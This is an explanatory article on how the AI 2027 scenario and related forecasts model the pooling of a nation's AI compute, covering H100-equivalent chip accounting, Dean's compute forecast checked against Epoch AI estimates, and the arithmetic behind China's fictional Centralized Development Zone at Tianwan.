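# How AI takeoff scenarios model the pooling of a nation's compute: AI 2027 and other forecasts

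## What it means to pool a nation's compute

Compute is the processing power that companies use to build and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. In the United States and China, many companies hold these chips and use them for many things besides building the most advanced AI. Pooling a nation's compute means using a large part of its chips for a single AI project.

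In some forecasts of very fast AI progress, a government pools its nation's compute. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells such a story month by month, and pooling happens twice in it. China pools compute in its Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant, and the United States does so through a merger under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense.

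### Why compute matters

AI models improve for two broad reasons. Developers put more compute into them, and researchers find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit each with about half of past progress. The two are hard to separate, though, because finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute.

Training is the best-known use. The developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. But a company also needs chips to generate synthetic data (material that existing models write for the next one to learn from), to test research ideas, and to serve customers. And once AI models can do research themselves, the company needs chips to run those AI researchers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated how a leading company divides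 its chips among these jobs, with OpenAI as the model for 2024:

| Use of the company's chips | 2024 | Late 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and the 2027 column assumes that AI progress becomes very fast that year. The share for experiments jumps because, if AI does most of the research work, ideas and code become plentiful and the chips needed to test them become scarce. Dean holds the share for running AI researchers at 6% because adding more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments. In the story, the leading company runs the equivalent of 50,000 top human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person, but its research on algorithms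 goes only four times faster.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives some more recent support to the idea that experiments are a bottleneck. It names compute for experiments as a likely driver of the speedup in AI progress during 2026. If that is right, a government that pools chips gets faster research as well as bigger models.

### Counting chips

A raw count of chips is a poor measure of compute because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the standard for advanced AI work in 2024. Dean divides each chip's total processing performance, a rating of how much calculation it can do per second, by the H100's rating of about 15,800. *AI 2027* counts one Huawei 910C as about 0.4 H100e and one Nvidia GB300 as about 7.5.

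Dean also excludes weak chips. "AI-relevant compute" covers only chips with a performance rating of at least 4,000 and a performance density (the rating divided by the chip's area) of at least 4, which roughly means chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. By this measure, the world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025, and Dean expected 100 million by the end of 2027.

The H100e unit measures calculation, which suits training, but the speed of a running model depends more on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory. Dean switches to a memory-based unit when estimating how many AI researchers a company could run. Two projects with equal H100e might therefore be well matched in training but rather less so in running the trained models.

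### Owning chips and using them

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, and Amazon rents them to Anthropic. Google and Meta use their own chips, but in 2024 they put only about 30% of them toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the rest ran recommendation systems, which choose what people see online.

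Companies' relative strength can look very different depending on whether compute is measured by ownership or by use. By Dean's estimates, Google owned 21% of the world's AI-relevant compute at the end of 2024 but used only about 6% of the world total for AGI development. OpenAI, which rented its chips, used about 5%, nearly as much as Google. The distinction also means that a government can pool compute without buying any chips, as long as it can decide whose work runs on them.

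The same gap between having and using exists for whole countries. Three quantities capture it:

- **National share** is the fraction of the world's AI-relevant compute that one country's companies and government hold.
- **Pooled fraction** is the part of that country's compute that works for its single largest AI project.
- **Project share** is the part of the world's compute that this one project can use.

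They fit together by multiplication:

project share = national share × pooled fraction

The pooled fraction is above zero even if the government does nothing, because some company always has the largest project. The compute ratio, which is used to compare the two countries, is the leading US project's compute divided by the leading Chinese project's compute.

An invented example shows how much the pooled fraction can matter. Suppose that Country A holds 60% of the world's compute and Country B holds 20%. A's chips are scattered among competing companies, and its largest project uses 20% of them. B's government has gathered 75% of its chips into one project. Then:

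- A's project share is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, or 12% of the world's compute.
- B's project share is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15%.

Country B has a third as many chips as Country A, but its project is a quarter larger because the fraction of its chips that it pools is 3.75 times A's.

But B's lead is fragile. If A pools half of its chips, its project share rises to 30%, twice B's. B can't do much in reply, because all of its chips come to only 20% of the world's. If A pooled more than a third of its chips, B couldn't catch up even by pooling all of its own. Pooling can put the smaller country ahead, but unless it gets more chips, it keeps that lead only while the larger one stays divided.

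The formula also somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling. It assumes that the computing power of all chips simply adds up, but different types are hard to connect, and mixing them makes training slower and more prone to failure. A pooled fraction close to 1 is also unrealistic in peacetime, since it would mean switching off the services those chips already run.

### Three degrees of pooling

"Pooling" can mean quite different things, and the formula applies to only some of them.

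The mildest version is sharing research findings. Companies tell each other which methods worked but keep running their own chips, so the pooled fraction of compute doesn't change. The leading project still gains, because it gets ideas that other companies used their own compute to find.

Companies can go further and divide tasks among separate data centers under one command, without moving any chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of one campus training a new model while another produces synthetic data and a third runs experiments. This raises the pooled fraction but takes time to arrange. In their story, the Chinese companies start by sharing only ideas because they are busy finishing work already under way, and they need about half a year to begin sharing model weights and splitting up jobs.

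The most complete form of pooling is to put the chips on one site, but AI 2027 suggests that this adds little computing advantage over linking separate sites. Its leading American company has a cluster of 2.5 million H100e spread over campuses across the country and connected by billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable. Apart from a delay of a few milliseconds as signals travel between them, the campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other.

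The main advantage of a single site is security. Spies might be able to tap long cables between data centers, especially at the junctions. After China steals a model in the story, the American company closes most of its outside connections but keeps the links between the data centers that train its models, because cutting them would slow the work too much. A project on one site can shut itself off from the outside far more easily, but it has to find enough electricity in one place, construct the buildings and wait for the chips.

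### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; and Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute supplement.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until it reached an ending. It then threw the draft away and did it again. According to the scenario's website, the project also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people.

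The story has two endings, which split in October 2027. In the race ending, which the authors wrote first, the United States continues at full speed. They later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from much the same starting point. Only the slowdown ending includes the American merger. The leading companies are fictional. OpenBrain leads in the United States, with its competitors three to nine months behind, and DeepCent leads in China, where it stands in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

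Lifland discussed how literally to take the scenario in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that he and his co-authors tried to make the broad course of events, including government involvement, the one they found most likely, but had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. On that reading, government intervention is part of the forecast, while the particular power plant is probably closer to an illustration.

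Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from taking over AI research to being far more capable than people at everything. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the takeoff in *AI 2027* as beginning with the full automation of coding and ending in superintelligence, all within 2027. A takeoff that short leaves little time to build a new site, so a government that wants its chips in one place has to start early.

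The AI Futures Project's AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier already accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run. It leaves out gains from adding more chips, so the project estimates that a multiplier of 4 only about doubles the overall pace of AI progress.

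The title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion about dates. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' mode for AGI, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later, as medians tend to be when a forecast includes a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists medians of 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

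By January 2026 the two medians had moved later, to December 2030 and January 2035, but the forecasts then began to get earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software work. In August the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

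The latest forecast, from November 10, 2026, is much more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows things down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. A report on the pace of progress at Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, influenced their forecast most. From that report, they calculate that AI help now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is about five months ahead of the scenario.

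Some observers disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli objects to the step from automating AI research, the subject of METR's findings, to outdoing experts in everything else. AI that excels at research might first need data from other fields, which could be slow to collect.

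## Who holds the compute before any pooling in AI 2027

How much a government gains by pooling chips depends on how many there are and who already uses them. AI 2027 takes both from Dean's compute forecast of April 2025. Dean calls the chapters on chip production and distribution uncertain but informed, and fairly independent of the rest of the story. They are also among the easiest parts of the scenario to check, since good estimates now exist for the end of 2025.

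### How fast the stock of chips grows

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by December 2027 is based on growth of about 2.25 times a year. Each year, chips become 1.35 times more efficient and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which multiply to about 2.23.

Efficiency here means performance per unit of chip area. Dean extends a historical trend measured by the research group Epoch AI, then checks it against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which Dean expected to be the standard in 2027, should have about six times the performance of an H100 and 2.4 times the area. It would therefore be about 2.5 times as efficient, which matches three years of growth by a factor of 1.35 a year.

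Dean identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production. Silicon wafers are less of a constraint, since in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Dean expects memory and packaging capacity to double each year but divides by 1.2 because each new generation of chips is harder to make, so production grows by a factor of roughly 1.65 a year.

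In this model, the world has 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Actual growth has been a little faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, of which perhaps 16 million were installed and running. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts more recent growth at 2.6 times a year. If the stock grew at that rate from the end of 2025, it would reach about 135 million H100e by the end of 2027, a third more than Dean expected.

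### Owners and users

Dean divides the world's chips twice, first among the companies that own them and then among the companies that use them. The near-term ownership figures start from spending plans. For example, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025, and Dean assumes 70% would buy AI servers at $23,000 per H100e, which comes to about 2.4 million H100e. The figures for 2027 rest more on judgment about which companies will earn enough from AI to keep building.

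| Owner | End of 2024 | December 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | about 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| Leading AI company | – | 6% |
| Rest of the US | 18% | 9% |
| China's Big Four | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

Dean gives no 2024 figure for Amazon, so the table shows what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total. The Big Four are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The "leading AI company" is a developer that rents its chips today but starts to build its own data centers in late 2026. Dean expects it to spend about $90 billion on those data centers.

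The division by user looks quite different because of renting. Dean assumes for the sake of illustration that OpenAI stays in the lead.

| User | End of 2024 | December 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, AGI work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, AGI work | 4% | 6% |
| China, AGI work | 2% or 3% | 12% |
| Rest of the US | 23% | 11% |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

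These rows leave out about a third of the world's AI-relevant compute in 2024, which Google, Meta and China used for work other than AGI. By the end of 2027 the rows include almost all AI-relevant compute, because Dean expects all three to use most of their chips for AGI.

### The market pools American compute first

AI 2027 forecasts that OpenAI's share of the world's compute will quadruple without any government action. The world total also grows about tenfold, so OpenAI ends up with roughly 40 times the compute it had at the end of 2024.

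AI revenue drives the change. Dean expects it to reach tens of billions of dollars a year, which justifies bigger data centers for the companies that sell the models. In the forecast, Google raises the share of its chips used for AGI work from 30% to 90%, and Meta raises its share from 30% to 80%. The combined share of smaller American users, who can't pay as much, falls by half. Dean also expects the leading company's advantage to grow, since that company earns more and gets more research help from its own AI. Dean calls this relatively uncertain and suggests reading the "leading AI company" as any of the top three.

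The market raises the pooled fraction about fourfold in this shift. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up essay to the scenario by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024. OpenAI's 5% of world compute was then about 7% of the American total. In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and all US companies together have 70%, so OpenBrain has 29% of the American total. The merger that the White House later considers would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, a smaller, 2.5-fold increase.

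But the fourfold rise depends on a low starting point. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project puts the leading American company's share at 10% to 15% in 2025 and expects 15% to 20% in 2026 and 2027, a much smaller rise. The higher start probably reflects Google, which the essay lists with about 15% of the world's compute, while noting that not all of it goes to AI. Counting only the chips used for AGI work, as Dean does, makes the market's effect look much larger.

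In the table, Chinese companies' total share of use barely changes, from 14% to about 13%, but the part they give to AGI work rises to 90%. Dean lists the result as a single 12% share because the forecast has China's companies unifying into one national effort. The five American developers hold 65% between them and remain rivals. The American figures therefore show how a market might distribute compute without government intervention, while the Chinese figure already assumes government pooling. Without that pooling, the 12% would be divided among several competing companies. DeepSeek, the best known of them, had barely 1% of the world's compute by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

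### Where the figures disagree

The scenario, the compute forecast and the follow-up essay come from the same small group, but their national totals don't match:

| Source of the figure | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by owner, December 2027 | 87% | 8% (Big Four only) | 5% |
| Forecast by user, December 2027 | at least 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Scenario text, August 2027 | 70% | 10% | 20% (remainder) |
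| Follow-up essay, 2024 through 2027 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Some of the gap between the first two rows is real. American companies own chips that foreign customers rent, so the US share of ownership should be higher than its share of use. But the AI Futures Project doesn't explain the scenario's 70%, and that figure is hard to derive from Dean's tables, where the five leading developers have 65% and the rest of the US has 11%. Those add up to 76% before counting Google's and Meta's other work.

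China's 13% has a similar problem. For 2024, Dean counted everything the Big Four owned plus half of what the "rest of the world" owned, because many of those chips sit in Malaysia and Singapore and probably serve Chinese companies. Applying the same rule to the 2027 table gives 8% plus 2.5%, or 10.5%, which is close to the 10% in the scenario text but not to the 13% in Dean's forecast. Smuggled chips might account for the difference, since Dean expects other Chinese companies to receive a lot of them.

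Dean also gives inconsistent starting figures for China. One passage says that China gave 20% of its compute to AGI work in late 2024, or 3% of the world total. Another puts these figures at 40% and 2%, which can't be right, because 40% of China's 14% share of world compute is almost 6%. Dean probably intended the 20% figure, which fits the arithmetic. With that starting point, the forecast assumes that the share of China's compute going to AGI work rises more than fourfold in about three years, to 90%, whereas from 40% it would only a little more than double.

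Dean also makes a smaller error about xAI. He treats the company as using exactly the chips it owns, but one table shows it owning 9% of the world's compute and the other shows it using 12%.

None of this changes the main projects' shares much. The leading American project has about 20% in both the forecast and the scenario, and the Chinese project has 10% to 12%. The national totals matter more for a merger, since they limit how much the government could add to the leader's share. In Dean's table the other four American developers have 45 points, more than the 30 needed to raise the leader from 20% to 50% in the scenario.

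### What American developers really use

In September 2026, Epoch AI released estimates of how much compute the five largest American developers use for research, training and serving customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the end of 2025, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds figures for the end of 2024 and explains the method. Companies rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI infers its figures from electricity, spending and the known size of data centers.

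OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold each year, with a delay of a few months for installation. An H100 in a data center draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100s. But much of OpenAI's fleet was Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which does more computation per watt, so the estimate comes to 1.74 million H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million.

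Estimates for the other companies involve more guesswork. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that the company owned and counts 69% as installed. Half of the installed chips serve Google's cloud business and half serve Google itself. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, accounts for 35% of the cloud half, mostly through business customers who use its models, and 57% of the internal half. The resulting estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, with a very wide range.

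The table compares these estimates with Dean's forecast. The 2027 column converts Dean's shares to H100e using a world total of 100 million. Two of Dean's 2024 figures are also converted from shares.

| Developer | Dean's figure, end of 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Dean's forecast, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 386,000 | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 20M |
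| Google DeepMind | about 510,000 | 420,000 | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 16M |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | 11M |
| Meta's AI laboratory | about 340,000 | 248,000 | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | 6M |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 200,000 | 203,000 | 0.62M (0.55M–0.70M) | 12M |
| Total | about 1.9M | about 1.5M | about 6.1M | 65M |

Dean's starting estimates were somewhat too high, especially for Anthropic, but the trend was about right. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e were about 31% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Dean forecast that their share would rise from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% at the end of 2027, which at a constant growth rate implies 31% at the end of 2025. The developers held 38% of the 16 million H100e that were probably running. Both shares are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that most AI compute was still outside the leading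 laboratories.

OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share rose by half, which is the yearly rate Dean forecast for the leading company. Dean also expected the leader to need around 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the low double digits.

Two differences in definition make the comparison less exact. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Epoch AI does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. It is also hard to separate Google DeepMind's work from the rest of Google's, and the same problem applies to Meta.

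A company's total is also larger than what its AI project can use for research. In 2025, OpenAI spent about half of its compute on serving customers, compared with the 30% Dean had expected. That left around 900,000 H100e for research and training at the end of the year. AI 2027 depends on the leading company sharply shifting compute away from serving customers in 2027, and OpenAI would have to shift more than the scenario assumed.

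### One leader or several

The forecast has been less accurate about which companies gain compute. Dean predicted that xAI would grow to 12% of the world's compute. In 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, began renting chips to competitors instead. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 280,000 H100e, and part of its successor for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent a similar amount of compute starting in October. By mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e left for its own use, far below the 12 million Dean predicted.

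In these deals, as in the White House's plan in the scenario, a trailing company's data centers go to a stronger one, but on a smaller scale, by contract and at a high price. The deals also suggest that the market can move existing chips between rivals within months.

The buyer in this case, though, was not the company with the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the industry. If they keep growing a third faster than the world total, the rate in Epoch AI's illustration, they will have roughly 27% to 36% by the end of 2027. Dean forecasts 31% for the two, with 20% for OpenAI and 11% for Anthropic. But Anthropic has been catching up, and an even split would give each about 15%.

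That would matter to the scenario, because the pooled fraction counts only the largest project. Two companies with 15% each may together be as strong as Dean expected, but neither has OpenBrain's 20%, and a Chinese project with 12% would be much closer to each of them. Google DeepMind could also already be the leader, since the top of its range for the end of 2025 is higher than the top of OpenAI's.

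Growth from concentration also ends eventually. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. A leader that already has 20% could multiply its compute by five only once, by taking every other chip in the world.

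## China's Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant

Dean's forecast treats China's AI companies as a single national effort by the end of 2027. In the scenario, this consolidation starts in mid-2026, about a year before the White House draws up its own merger plan. The Chinese government makes the companies work together under DeepCent and sends most of the country's new chips to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ).

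### China's chips in mid-2026

In the scenario, China has 3 million H100e in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier and about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. Those figures imply a world total of 25 million, which fits Dean's forecast of 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later.

American export controls stop Chinese companies from openly buying the best chips, so they get most of their new compute in other ways. The AI Futures Project breaks down the 1.5 million H100e that China adds between mid-2025 and mid-2026:

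| Source | Number of chips | H100e | Share of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic (Huawei 910C) | 2 million | 800,000 | 53% |
| Smuggled (Nvidia GB300) | 60,000 | 450,000 | 30% |
| Legal imports (such as Nvidia's H20 and B20) | about 1 million | 250,000 | 17% |

Huawei supplies just over half of the new compute, but China's domestic chips are about three years behind the best ones from Taiwan.

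DeepCent does impressive work with the resources it has, and its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. For comparison, the AI Futures Project cites DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which rivaled a model OpenAI had released only a month earlier. The project thinks the true gap was longer, because OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 for some time before releasing its own model.

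### Why the General Secretary changes course

Until then, the General Secretary of the Communist Party has avoided a big push on AI because he wants China to stay strong in manufacturing and distrusts software companies. The party has put serious effort into the chip industry but much less into companies that build AI models. Then hawks in the party warn him that China can't keep ignoring the race to AGI, and he commits to it fully.

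The pooling begins because China's leader changes his mind, and no crisis forces him to. China hasn't yet stolen OpenBrain's most capable model, and the United States hasn't yet attacked Chinese data centers. The date of a leader's change of mind is much harder to forecast than chip counts. The AI Futures Project based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 heavily on extending trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, but that method can't predict when he will change course. If the hawks had needed another year to persuade the leader, the zone would have held perhaps a tenth of China's compute in August 2027 instead of 60%.

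Some party members want to go further and discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan. Unlike pooling, either would reduce the supply of new American chips. In the scenario, TSMC still makes more than 80% of them in August 2027.

### From shared ideas to a single project

The General Secretary starts to nationalize AI research and immediately sets up a way for companies to share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they share algorithms, data and compute. The Centralized Development Zone is to house a huge new data center for DeepCent, along with highly secure offices and homes for the researchers.

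AI 2027 has almost 50% of China's AI-relevant compute working for the collective in mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips going to the zone. The 50% is made up of existing chips, which stay in the member companies' own data centers. It is a high estimate of the share pooled at this stage, because the companies share only ideas at first. Their chips are better counted as one project's compute from the end of the year, when the companies begin to divide up the work.

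The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why the collective doesn't get the other half. Chinese companies need many of those chips to run services, especially the systems that recommend content on websites and social networks, and many of the chips sit in small clusters scattered around the country. The zone doesn't get all the new chips either, because companies have already secured large deliveries for other uses and don't want to give everything to the national effort. Even so, the zone's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of 2026.

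Sending even 80% of new compute to the zone would take a lot of government control. If new chips keep arriving in the same mix as before, Huawei's chips and legal imports will make up 70% of the new compute. The government could probably redirect those by giving orders to Huawei and the importers. To reach 80%, it would also need at least a third of the smuggled chips, which are harder to track.

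Chips abroad may also limit the zone's share of China's compute. Dean counts chips in Malaysia and Singapore toward China's total, and they would make up about a quarter of it at the end of 2027. If the scenario's totals include these chips, the zone can't hold much more than three quarters of China's compute unless someone ships them there.

### How large the zone becomes

AI 2027 gives the zone's size in February and August 2027, and a chart on its website extends the zone's share of China's compute to December. In this table, China's totals for February and August are the zone's chip count divided by its share. The December total is Dean's forecast of 13% of 100 million H100e, and the zone's chip count is 70% of that total, based on the chart.

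| Date | China's total (H100e) | In the zone (H100e) | Zone's share | Zone's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3M | about 0 | about 0% | – |
| February 2027 | 5M | 2M | 40% | 2 GW |
| August 2027 | 8.3M | 5M | 60% | 4 GW |
| December 2027 | 13M | 9M | 70% | – |

DeepCent also uses chips outside the zone for less sensitive work. In August these make up another 15% of China's compute, which brings the pooled fraction to 75%, or about 6.3 million H100e.

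The scenario's main text is less precise. It gives DeepCent "almost all" of China's compute but counts China's entire 10% of the world total as DeepCent's. If 75% of China's compute were pooled, DeepCent's share of the world total would be 7.5%.

That is still more than DeepCent had in mid-2026, when the collective had at most half of China's 12% share of the world's compute, or 6%. China's share then falls to 10%, but pooling more than makes up for the loss.

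For Chinese companies outside the AI project, the pooling mostly slows the growth of their compute rather than reducing it. Compute outside the collective grows only about 40%, from about 1.5 million H100e in mid-2026 to about 2.1 million in August 2027, while the national total nearly triples.

### The arithmetic of redirecting new chips

The zone can reach a large share without taking any chips that are already in use. Suppose that China has C₀ of compute when the redirection starts and Cₜ at some later date. The new chips then amount to Cₜ − C₀. If a fraction *a* of them goes to the zone, the zone holds *a*(Cₜ − C₀). Dividing by the national total gives:

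zone's share = *a*(1 − C₀/Cₜ)

This assumes that the zone starts empty, that no old chips move there and that no chips wear out. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so ignoring worn-out chips shouldn't matter much over a year and a half.

From mid-2026 to February 2027, China's total grows from 3 million to 5 million H100e. With 80% of the new chips going to the zone, its share should be:

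0.8 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.32

That is 32%, or 1.6 million H100e, but the scenario has 40% and 2 million. The AI Futures Project explains its figure by noting that China's compute has doubled since early 2026, which gives:

0.8 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.40

But the zone doesn't exist in early 2026. If China's compute doubles to 5 million H100e, it must have started at 2.5 million, but China already has 3 million when the redirection begins. The calculation therefore includes 500,000 H100e that arrived before the zone existed. It assigns 80% of those, or 400,000, to the zone, which accounts for the difference between 2 million and 1.6 million.

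The scenario's 40% could still be right if China moved 400,000 H100e of existing chips to the site, or if it sent every new chip there, since 1 × (1 − 3/5) = 40%. The AI Futures Project puts the share of new chips sent there in late 2026 at 80% in one footnote and above 90% in another. But even 90% for the whole period would bring the zone only to 36%.

The error makes little difference by August. China adds 3.3 million H100e between February and August, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario, close to 100% of new chips are going to the zone by then. If the zone starts with 2 million, it needs 90% of the additions to reach 5 million. If it starts with 1.6 million and gets all of them, it reaches 4.9 million, or 59% of China's total.

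### Why control of new chips is enough

The method works because the stock of chips grows quickly. When the stock doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old, so a government that controls only deliveries soon controls a large part of the total. The next table shows the zone's share of the national stock when it receives 80% of new chips, at different growth rates. The top row uses Dean's forecast for global growth.

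| Growth per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 27% | 44% | 64% |
| 2 times | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.2 times | 7% | 13% | 24% |

If the stock of chips grew by only 20% a year, the government would have to take chips from running data centers to get a large share quickly. That would interrupt services people use every day and give the companies more reason to resist. Redirecting deliveries avoids most of this and gives the zone the newest chips.

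The zone is vulnerable because it depends on a steady supply of new chips. In mid-2026, legal and smuggled Nvidia chips provide 47% of China's new compute. If the United States managed to stop both, the supply of new compute would fall by almost half and the zone would fill much more slowly. In the scenario, the White House tightens export controls in August 2027, but by then the zone already has most of China's chips.

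The formula also caps the zone's share of China's compute at *a*, the fraction of new chips it receives, however long the redirection goes on. If that fraction stayed at 80%, the zone's share would approach 80%.

### The cost of mixed chips

The zone's hardware would be less uniform than H100e figures make it look. The 1.5 million H100e that China adds in the year to mid-2026 come from about 3.1 million chips of several kinds. At the scenario's rate of 7.5 H100e each, 200,000 GB300s would provide the same compute, so China needs about 15 times as many chips as a company buying only GB300s would.

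This matters most in training, when thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and repeatedly exchange results. More chips need more connections, and faster chips often have to wait for slower ones. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the mixture of chips to strain the zone's network.

DeepCent also has software problems. Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which doesn't run on Huawei's chips. DeepCent's training code has to handle hardware with different specifications, so it is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. DeepCent is also behind the American companies in keeping chips busy, which involves work such as scheduling jobs and delivering data on time.

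In the scenario, most of these losses disappear within about a month. China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's strongest model, in February 2027, and DeepCent uses it to fix the problem. The AI Futures Project reasons that getting mixed chips to run well mostly takes effort and testing, which suits an AI that is almost as good at research engineering as the top human experts. Afterward, DeepCent uses its chips nearly as efficiently as its American competitors use theirs.

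Part of the benefit of pooling therefore depends on the theft of Agent-2. Without it, DeepCent would have to do the same engineering with weaker models, and the losses could last much longer. The chip counts wouldn't include these losses, because H100e measures the chips' rated performance. If mixing chip types cut the zone's output by a fifth, for example, its 5 million H100e in August would do the work of 4 million.

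DeepCent could still avoid some of the trouble by giving each type of chip its own jobs. Copies of a model that write synthetic data can run separately, and so can many small experiments. In Dean's forecast for the leading company, training runs take up only 20% to 30% of compute in 2027. If DeepCent divides its compute similarly, it could reserve its best-matched chips for training and use the rest elsewhere.

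### What the zone does for security

After the theft of Agent-2, the President orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage because the zone has closed its outside connections (airgapping) and separated its internal systems and teams from one another.

At that point, though, 60% of China's compute is still outside the zone. The scenario's outcome makes sense only if the attackers can't do much harm there either, or if DeepCent's most important work has already moved to Tianwan. By August, China fears further attacks, so it leaves chips out of the central effort if their sites lack hardened security.

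The housing also has a security purpose, because people can pass on many algorithmic secrets in conversation. OpenBrain's employees work in San Francisco, where they go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies, and one spy among them sends secrets to Beijing until the government starts wiretapping the staff. Running a spy among researchers who live and work inside a guarded site would be much harder.

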